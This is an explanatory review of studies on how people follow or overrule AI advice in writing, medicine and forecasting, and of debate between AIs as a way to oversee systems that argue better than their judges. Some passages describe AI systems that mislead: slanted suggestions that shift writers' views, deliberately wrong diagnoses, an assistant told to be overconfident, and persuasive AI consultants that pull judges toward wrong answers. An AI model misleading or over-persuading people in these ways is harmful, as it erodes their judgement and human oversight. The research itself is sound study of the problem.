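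Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased AI suggestions influenced people more than ready-made arguments did, which implies that the content of the arguments doesn't explain the whole effect. People may partly persuade themselves by writing the biased view out. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their attitudes.

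For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an AI assistant that made slanted suggestions, to find out how the suggestions influenced them. They showed each person a replay of the session and asked about their decisions. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before people had finished thinking of their own ideas. The writers then switched to deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion, and often built on it. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

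Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions. People who saw suggestions about a topic were more likely to write about it, even after accounting for text they had accepted directly. Some might have written about the topic anyway, since the AI based its suggestions on what they had already typed. But slanted suggestions changed what people wrote in the randomised experiments, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

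The suggestions may have persuaded these writers even if they didn't feel less able than the AI. The influence is also hard to detect from a record of accepted and rejected suggestions. If a writer rejects a suggested sentence and then makes the same point in their own words, the record will show that they overruled the AI.

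## Checking AI advice in medicine

Doctors and nurses are trained to make the decisions on which they check an AI's advice, unlike most people who use a chatbot to answer puzzles or film questions. They also range from first-year trainees to specialists with decades of practice. If feeling less able than an AI makes people defer to it, junior clinicians should defer most. They usually do, but they also know less, so seniority is only a rough measure of how much less able than the AI someone feels.

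### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is a standard system for describing breast images, and the category helps doctors decide what to do next. For every image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI.

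The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table combines the accuracy figures with details of the radiologists' experience from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Number | Average mammography experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
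|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the study described in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The researchers had expected wrong suggestions to affect less experienced readers, but Dratsch calls the effect on very experienced ones surprising.

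Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much of each drop came from wrong suggestions misleading radiologists and how much from correct ones helping them. It also can't show how much the ten correct suggestions at the start mattered, because every radiologist saw them. The AI might have had less influence if it had made a mistake on the second image.

The inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of the AI's correct suggestions. If the averages in the table apply to the last 40 mammograms, these radiologists got about 62% of them right and the very experienced group got about 71%, while copying every suggestion would have given 70%. On accuracy alone, the inexperienced group would have done better by always deferring to the AI, even though its mistakes misled them most.

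A later eye-tracking study suggests that radiologists may also look less carefully when an AI misses something. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Readers also looked at those cases less often and for less time. They may therefore have missed at least some of the cancers because they never examined them properly, rather than because they noticed them and decided not to report them.

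### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give a doctor a full diagnosis with reasons, which may be harder to dismiss than a category beside an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

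The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

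| | Recommendations without planted errors | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages understate the effect of the errors because half of the second group's cases had none. If the second group did as well on those cases as the first group, its doctors got the right first-choice diagnosis on only about 62% of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

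Lack of knowledge is a less convincing explanation here than in the mammography experiment, since the researchers chose errors they thought the doctors could spot. But doctors who didn't feel less able than ChatGPT might still have missed the errors because they were short of time or found its explanations persuasive. The trial also had no group without AI and no group without the training, so it can't show whether the flawed recommendations made doctors perform worse than they would have alone, or whether the training reduced any such effect.

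In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 doctors and nurses to judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated, meaning softened by moisture. The participants first assessed images without AI, to test their own ability, and then assessed images with an AI's recommendation.

The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high when the AI's recommendation was right as when it was wrong. For example, someone with a 40% chance of being correct after a wrong recommendation would have an 87% chance after a right one. People who had done well without the AI had about 2.4 times the odds of a correct decision, and those with longer work experience had about 1.9 times the odds. Trust in AI made no significant difference, although it was the most consistent predictor of following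 wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments.

Another problem with counting agreement is that a doctor can make the same mistake as an AI without having been influenced by it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, chosen at random, an AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the rest, it produced suggestions that the doctor couldn't see.

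When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. Much of the apparent over-reliance was therefore error that the doctors would have made anyway. The AI's influence may explain the 17-percentage-point difference, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the data are consistent with anything from a slight reduction in agreement with the AI to a large increase.

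The AI still helped overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The AI's effect on their first choice was less certain. The researchers chose difficult cases and barred the doctors from using other diagnostic aids, so the benefit in everyday practice could be smaller. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the AI.

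### What seniority shows

The largest difference between junior and senior doctors comes from a small simulation. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of cancer risk. The estimates were either consistent with expert opinion or deliberately wrong. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were more advanced and had all completed a breast-imaging rotation.

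The junior residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The advanced residents' rate barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The juniors' accuracy fell from 92% to 48% in cases of cancer that the AI had called low-risk, and from 76% to 48% in harmless cases that it had called high-risk.

Juniors who worry about missing a cancer have a reason to accept a warning but not false reassurance, so the direction of the errors helps show whether worry led them to accept wrong advice. Worry could explain why the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study followed suggestions that were too high much more than the other groups did, but it can't explain why the Turkish residents also accepted estimates that were too low.

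Those residents' ratings of the AI suggest that the juniors had trouble telling its good estimates from its bad ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, the advanced residents' median confidence in the estimate was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. The juniors' medians were 4 and 3. The juniors trusted the right estimates less than the advanced residents did, but if they had mainly felt that the AI knew better, they should have trusted it more in both situations.

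Other experiments also fit this explanation. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct AI feedback raised students' accuracy by 13.0 percentage points, about the same as for all participants (13.4). Incorrect feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, twice the drop for all participants (4.8). General deference to the AI should also have made students gain more from correct feedback than participants overall did, especially if students had more room to improve.

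Junior doctors sometimes accept less AI advice than more experienced ones. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* compared clinicians' diagnoses of ear images before and after they saw an AI's. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, professors switched to the AI's 65.8% of the time, junior residents 79.7% and senior residents 84.0%. But junior residents were much worse than senior residents at choosing when to overrule the AI. They were right in only about 17% of the cases where they rejected its diagnosis, compared with 47% for senior residents and 42% for professors.

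*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, with similarly mixed results. Ten examined how expertise affected clinicians' use of AI advice. In five of these, experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts, and the other five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

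Age and job title can be even poorer guides to ability. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier study of wounds, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues gave 210 doctors and nurses AI recommendations, half of them wrong, without warning that any could be wrong. People with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, and people without it agreed with 46%. Age made no difference. Doctors agreed with slightly fewer than nurses (37.5% against 39.4%), and the gap grew to about 9 percentage points after adjusting for skill, training and other differences.

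The researchers suggest that doctors may doubt their own diagnostic abilities less than nurses do. That would fit the idea that feeling inferior makes people defer, but the researchers didn't measure self-doubt. They had already tested everyone's skill on images without the AI. If they had also asked people to rate their own ability, they could have compared equally skilled people who felt more or less able. That would have tested the idea much better than comparing juniors with seniors.

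Experience in medicine may also become a less reliable sign of skill as AI becomes routine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors' rate of finding precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they started using it regularly. The study compared periods before and after regular AI use began, so something else may have caused the fall. But if AI did cause it, doctors could gain years of experience while becoming less able to check the AI's work.

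### Clinicians' confidence in themselves

The mammography experiment measured radiologists' confidence in both the AI and themselves. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a median of 2. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that low confidence may have made this group more vulnerable to wrong advice from the AI.

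The ratings alone can't establish this, because the same radiologists had on average only five months' experience of mammography. They may have rated themselves low because they knew they were not yet good at it. They also had some reason to think highly of the AI, since its first ten suggestions had all been right. To separate confidence from skill, researchers would need to know whether, within each group, the less confident radiologists followed more of the wrong suggestions.

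Jackson and colleagues found a few studies that looked at individual confidence more directly. In two, less confident clinicians were more likely to change their initial decision when an AI disagreed with it. In another, more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice. These results match those from puzzles and share-price predictions, and confidence is just as hard to separate from ability here.

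The confidence clinicians report after seeing an AI's advice is harder to interpret. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to be more confident when the tool was on, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), and their confidence did not track the tool's accuracy.

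Changing what doctors believe about the source of advice gets closer to a causal test. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, researchers gave doctors advice on X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. Doctors rated the advice higher when they thought it came from an AI. They were most accurate when advice labelled as AI came with markings on the X-ray. All the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the AI label would have made them accept mistakes. Doctors who don't specialise in X-rays could also feel outmatched by either source, since a radiologist is an expert too.

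Jackson and colleagues' review also includes a study in which showing clinicians an AI's performance figures increased their trust in it, but the increase in trust doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes they would have accepted.

Clinicians usually emphasise their independence when describing how they use AI. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, nearly all of whom used AI at least several times a week. Fourteen said that decisions remained with the doctor. One said of AI's ideas, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Yet three acknowledged that an AI's answer had strongly influenced them or come close to doing so. Several thought general practitioners were especially susceptible because they often work alone. One said that in hospital they would call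 a senior doctor, but in general practice they were more inclined to ask AI, which had therefore partly replaced a superior who was expected to know more.

### Doctors who reject right advice

Doctors can also do harm by trusting themselves too much. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning when working alone. Doctors who could use it scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors who couldn't. The doctors with access to GPT-4 weren't shown the answers that scored 92%, so some may never have obtained the right advice. The trial is strong evidence that they failed to benefit from a better AI, but it is weaker evidence that they overruled it.

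The ear-image study is clearer evidence because the researchers recorded clinicians' diagnoses both before and after they saw the AI's. Clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of the 499 cases where it differed from their own, and 96% of those final diagnoses were right. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time. Across 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors after seeing the AI's advice and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. They would probably have done better still if they had accepted more of this AI's advice.

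*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found more resistance among doctors looking for signs of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. In 8%, a correct suggestion led them to fix an initial mistake. Non-experts were more likely than experts to fix a mistake this way. Experts were more likely to abandon a correct answer even though it matched the AI's. Pride in their own judgement can't easily explain the experts' reversals, since they were overruling themselves as well as the AI.

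Jackson and colleagues report that clinicians in real hospitals have also rejected AI recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgement, and that patient outcomes did not change as a result. In general, more experienced clinicians trusted AI less and were less likely to accept its advice, so they avoided some of its mistakes but also missed some of its help. Some of them probably thought, perhaps correctly in some cases, that they were better than the AI.

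Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, argue that rejecting good advice is the greater problem in medical imaging. Whether that holds elsewhere depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in their main set of mammograms, and researchers in the Pakistan trial put errors into half of the recommendations given to one group. Those rates make over-reliance easy to measure, but they make it look more harmful than it would be with an AI that rarely errs.

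Doctors who feel outmatched by AI are also increasingly right, at least on written cases. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* covers a 2026 paper in *Science* in which a language model did better than doctors on clinical reasoning tasks. The researchers caution that real decisions also rely on interpreting images and assessing patients at the bedside, which remained difficult for such systems. Experiments with written cases can't measure how well doctors use what they learn from examining a patient, because the doctor and the AI work from the same text.

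## Adjusting AI forecasts

A forecaster can partly overrule an AI, whereas a doctor checking an AI's diagnosis usually has to accept or reject it. If the AI gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates and the forecaster thinks it is 60%, the forecaster can settle on 72%. Researchers therefore measure how far people move towards the AI's forecast and how accurate they end up, rather than catch rates and false override rates, because a probability is rarely just right or wrong.

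Forecasters also often wait months to learn the outcome, and one outcome is weak evidence of who judged better. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability given and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose an AI gives 80% to events that do happen 80% of the time, and a forecaster always lowers this to 70%. The AI's score is better by 0.05 when the event happens and worse by 0.15 when it doesn't. On average, the adjustment worsens the forecaster's score by only 0.01 per question. It would take about 250 questions for that average difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck.

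Some of Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers received feedback immediately after each puzzle. But forecasters who feel outmatched by an AI, or who wrongly feel superior to it, may wait years for results that could change their minds.

### A good assistant and an overconfident one

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the dollar's value in roubles at the end of December and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea that month (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Everyone had to consult a chatbot at least once. Two groups used GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's newest models. The researchers instructed one group's chatbot to reason like a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and the other's to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before).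 The control group used a much weaker chatbot with instructions not to give forecasts.

The table shows how far forecasts were from the truth, on a scale that makes the six questions comparable. Lower numbers are better.

| | Control | Good assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average error, without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
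| Error of the group's median forecasts, all six | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Error of the group's median forecasts, without bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Compared with the control group, average error was 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident assistant. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant.

One question, about bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the network's computing power), distorts this comparison. Some people seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The median forecast was about 100,000 times higher among people with the overconfident assistant, which happened to bring them closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data,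 so this analysis is exploratory.

When the researchers asked the overconfident assistant the questions directly, its forecasts were 471% too high for migrants and 322% too high for the number of new AI papers. Its users were still more accurate on average than the control group. But without the bitcoin question, their median error was nearly twice as large as the control group's, which suggests that people did not see through the bad advice. Perhaps even a biased assistant stops some people from making wild guesses, which lowers the average error, while pulling the typical forecaster in the wrong direction.

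The experiment can't show how well people checked the advice, because nobody made a forecast before consulting the chatbot. Someone whose forecast was close to the AI's may have copied it or may have already had a similar number in mind. The control group had a chatbot too, so it is unclear whether people with the overconfident assistant did better than they would have without any AI.

More and less skilled forecasters benefited about equally from both assistants. This suggests that less skilled people didn't defer more, since they would then have gained more from the good assistant and less from the overconfident one. However, the researchers measured skill with only a few quick questions. GPT-4 Turbo is also far behind today's models, so the size of the gains is out of date.

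### How far people move

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played city managers for a university course assignment. They forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme, both before and after receiving advice. The advice was a number that supposedly came from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had written all of it in advance.

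When people saw only one source, the estimated weight of advice was 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 each for the personal AI and the human expert. When they saw both AIs, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to the city's AI and 0.28 to the personal AI.

Suppose someone first forecasts 400 applications and the city's AI recommends 600. With a weight of 0.65, they move 130 of the 200 towards it and submit 530. If they also see a recommendation of 500 from the personal AI, the estimated weights give

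0.35 × 400 + 0.37 × 600 + 0.28 × 500 = 502

Whether it was wise to hold back depends on the outcome. If 560 applications arrive, the forecast of 530 is closer than the city AI's or the person's own. If 620 arrive, the person's adjustment has increased the error from 20 to 90.

These weights are rough. When Liu and Sinchaisri averaged each person's weights for a single source and then averaged across people, they got only 0.38 to 0.44. The higher figures give more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast, so people probably moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when they disagreed with it more. Everyone also saw the sources in the same order and on different tasks, so the experiment can't show that people trusted the city's AI more than the human expert.

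In some later rounds, the researchers set the city AI's number so that the average of the two AIs' recommendations was exactly right. People had no way of knowing this, and their final forecasts were still off by 24.9 on average because they kept some of their own first forecast or weighted the two AIs unequally.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) found that people also seem to revise their answers more when they disagree more strongly with an AI. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the unexplained way in which an AI arrives at its advice.) The participants judged ages from photographs, which isn't forecasting, but they answered in probabilities. For each of 160 faces, 377 people gave the chance that the person was over 21, then saw an AI's verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer.

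Participants left 78.6% of their answers unchanged, mostly when the AI agreed with them. When they had been almost sure that someone was under 21 and the AI disagreed, their average estimate of the chance that the person was 21 or older rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When they had only leaned towards under 21, with estimates of 40% to 50%, the average rose by about 8 percentage points.

This is almost the reverse of what the AI's record justified. The AI gave the "over 21" verdict 2.75 times as often for people who were over 21 as for people who weren't. If its mistakes were unrelated to the participants' own, a first estimate of 2.5% should have risen to about 7%, and one of 45% to about 69%. The large adjustments may have been partly sensible, since people who are almost certain are often overconfident. But overall, participants adjusted their estimates too little. Their accuracy rose from 61.8%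 to 66.2%, while the AI's was 76.3%.

### Do forecasters feel outmatched?

No study seems to have directly measured whether forecasters feel less intelligent than an AI. Liu and Sinchaisri asked people how confident they were in each forecast, but did not analyse how their confidence related to the weight they gave the advice. In their experiment on share prices, Takayanagi and colleagues did not ask people to compare themselves with the AI either.

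In the age-guessing experiment, Kovach and colleagues told about half the participants that the AI was right roughly 76% of the time, better than most humans but worse than the very best. The information barely changed how people revised their answers. However, it also barely changed what they thought of the AI, since both groups later put its accuracy at about 67% or 68% on average. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when people come to believe that an AI is better than they are.

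In a survey after 160 rounds, people rated the AI's accuracy and their confidence in their own first answers. Those who rated the AI's accuracy 10 percentage points higher had given its advice about 0.03 more weight, and those who rated their own confidence 10 points higher had given it about 0.03 less. The two effects are nearly equal in size, which fits the idea that the weight depends on the gap between people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. But their choices during the rounds could have influenced their ratings.

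The evidence on expert forecasters is only anecdotal. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that a few top forecasters are no longer confident they can beat the AI systems. Alexander thinks the best humans and the best systems are too close to tell apart. Yet he rejected the forecasts of two of these systems, which put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's movement is working for such a treaty. He reasoned that the question was unlike those the systems had been shown to forecast well, but admitted that rejecting their answers was "a bad look". His case shows that someone who believes an AI is as good as the best forecasters may still overrule it on a question that matters to them.

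### AI against the best human forecasters

Whether expert forecasters should feel outmatched by AI is disputed. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, using statistical adjustments because the two groups have answered different questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of these, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar sites. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on questions about data series such as share prices.

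Failing to find a difference between two groups is weaker evidence than showing that they are equal. The Institute acknowledges that the margins of error are wide and that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, which makes the comparison less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It argues that the people in the 2024 comparison worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better by discussing questions in teams and revising their answers. It also argues that many of the questions depend on data that AI can easily look up, unlike the novel situations that clients ask about. AI systems may also simply copy market prices. An older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994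 with the prices supplied with the questions.

The objection about copying has some support, but it also weakens the human benchmark. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, as of 11 August, no ForecastBench entrant had beaten the market price it received, after correcting for the number of entrants tested. The superforecasters' median had not beaten it either. The market questions therefore give little evidence that the entrants or the superforecasters add much to the information already in the market price.

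Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid some of these problems, because ten professional forecasters answer new questions each time and the AI systems can't see their answers. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best AI systems scored 20 points per question below the professionals. Metaculus reports that the gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026, too small to distinguish from chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points by summer, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

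On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Teams of superforecasters who discuss questions and update their forecasts may still be more accurate, particularly where data is scarce, but the evidence for this is weaker. Good Judgment says, for example, that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market in predicting US Federal Reserve decisions. An AI system that the Financial Times tested only matched the market, and it cited market-based trackers in its explanations.

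### When a forecaster should adjust

An AI that matches the best forecasters is better than most people who will review its forecasts. By the earlier formula for combining two estimates, the best weight of advice is 0.5 for a forecaster whose errors are typically as large as the AI's, however much the errors overlap. It was at least 0.8 in the earlier example of a person whose errors were twice as large. Most forecasters should therefore stay close to the AI's number unless they know something its forecast leaves out.

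A person who forecasts as well as the AI may still add little to its forecast if the two make similar errors. When their errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the two forecasts cuts the average squared error by 25%. At a correlation of 0.963, which Byun and Wilder found between people and GPT-5 models on ForecastBench, averaging cuts it by less than 2%.

One good reason to adjust an AI forecast is a specific fault that the forecaster can check. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) lists several from the perspective of a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company. AI systems can't always read web pages that people can. They sometimes misapply probability or are too confident in their reasoning, and they miss connections that other forecasters would make. If the AI couldn't open the election results that a question depends on, a forecaster who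 has read them should overrule it. If the forecaster and the AI both relied on the same market price, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The type of question is a weaker guide to when to adjust an AI forecast. In the spring tournament, the AI team beat the professionals on questions with numerical answers and lost to them on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but Metaculus warns that these samples were small.

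Large disagreements with an AI deserve most of a forecaster's time. If one of the two probabilities is correct, using the other worsens the expected Brier score by the square of the difference between them. Choosing wrongly therefore adds 0.0025 to the expected score when the two are 5 percentage points apart, and 0.09, or 36 times as much, when they are 30 points apart. Forecasters can also learn sooner whether a large adjustment is a mistake. In the earlier example, it took about 250 questions to establish that lowering a correct 80% to 70% was a mistake. If the forecaster had lowered it to 50%, about 28 would have been enough.

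## Judging debates between AIs that argue better than the judge

A forecaster or radiologist who feels outmatched by an AI can accept its answer, but not if two equally capable AIs give opposite answers. Both outmatch the judge, who then needs some other reason to choose between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AIs in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than people. If feeling less able than an AI makes people defer to it, debate should also reduce that deference.

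### How debate and consultancy work

A debate starts with a question and two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Researchers usually assign the answers to two copies of the same model. In each round, both debaters write their arguments at the same time. They can read and attack each other's arguments from earlier rounds, but not from the current one. After a fixed number of rounds, often three, a judge who doesn't know the answer reads the transcript and picks a side. In some versions, the judge can ask questions between rounds.

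In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer while the judge questions it. The researchers assign it the right answer half the time. With the AI right half the time, the earlier formula for accuracy after review becomes

final accuracy = 0.5 + (h − f)/2

where h is the catch rate and f is the false override rate. A judge who always agrees with the consultant has rates of 0 and scores 50%. Consultancy is therefore a harsh version of ordinary AI advice, in which deferring is no better than tossing a coin.

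Debate also spares the judge some of the work of finding mistakes. A judge questioning a consultant has to know what to ask, whereas in a debate the other debater has the job of pointing out flaws. Supporters of debate assume it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, so the debater with the right answer should have an advantage.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported some of the first encouraging results with AI debaters and human judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked quotations that matched the text as verified. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with about 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

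The judges' mistakes fit the idea that debaters do some of the checking for them. In consultancy, judges most often went wrong because they failed to draw out the quotations that would have exposed a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In debate, they usually went wrong because the debater with the right answer argued poorly. Letting judges ask questions during a debate did not make them more accurate.

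Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, mainly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The judge agreed more often with more persuasive consultants and became less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. The judge in these tests was another AI, GPT-4-Turbo, so the results don't establish that people respond the same way.

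*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) contains some evidence about how people respond to a single adviser. In one experiment, an adviser argued against the participant's answer to a reasoning question and was right about half the time. GPT-5 changed people's minds 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. As a result, people's final answers were right about 58% of the time with the AI and 66% with the less persuasive human advisers, although a difference of this size could be due to chance.

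### Unfamiliar topics

Khan and colleagues' debaters had an advantage over the judges because only the debaters could read the story. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied a more general advantage. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten scientific and technological developments before judges who were not experts in them. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or paid for research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

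The study included 507 people. Each chose an answer, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then answered again. Some groups answered a related question instead, or went on to discuss the debate with other people or with two AIs. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Procedure | Judges or groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 judges | 51.3% | 48.8% |
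| Debate | 92 judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 judges | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 judges | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 105 judges | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the gains from ordinary debate and the two kinds of voting were statistically significant. In the ordinary debate group, 19 people corrected a wrong answer and 4 abandoned a right one. In the consultancy group, 16 corrected a wrong answer and 18 abandoned a right one.

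Consultancy still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. An organisation that chose between the two methods based on reviewers' reported confidence would have picked consultancy, even though it didn't work.

The 16-point gain from debate probably overstates the benefit, because that group started out worse than chance. The two discussion groups also answered alone straight after reading a debate, and across all three groups accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a gain of about 10 points. Debate improved accuracy and consultancy did not, but the difference between their final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could be due to chance.

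After the experiment, the researchers used the same data to calculate how groups of three people who had read the same debate would have voted. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups, only two more than a simple majority vote. Discussion added almost nothing, since the participants who talked with other people had already reached 63.0% accuracy before the discussion.

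Weaker AI models benefited less reliably from judging debates. When the models weren't told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that some models had little to gain because they could already answer many of the questions correctly.

### Judges with strong beliefs

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which most people have only weak opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream scientific views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. The AI, GPT-4o, had reference sources to cite, and judges could question it in both the 448 debate sessions and the 448 consultancy sessions.

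| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate led to more accurate final answers than consultancy overall and among people with mainstream views, but the difference among sceptical people was not statistically significant. The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers claims about climate change, and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 percentage points with human judges across the two topics.

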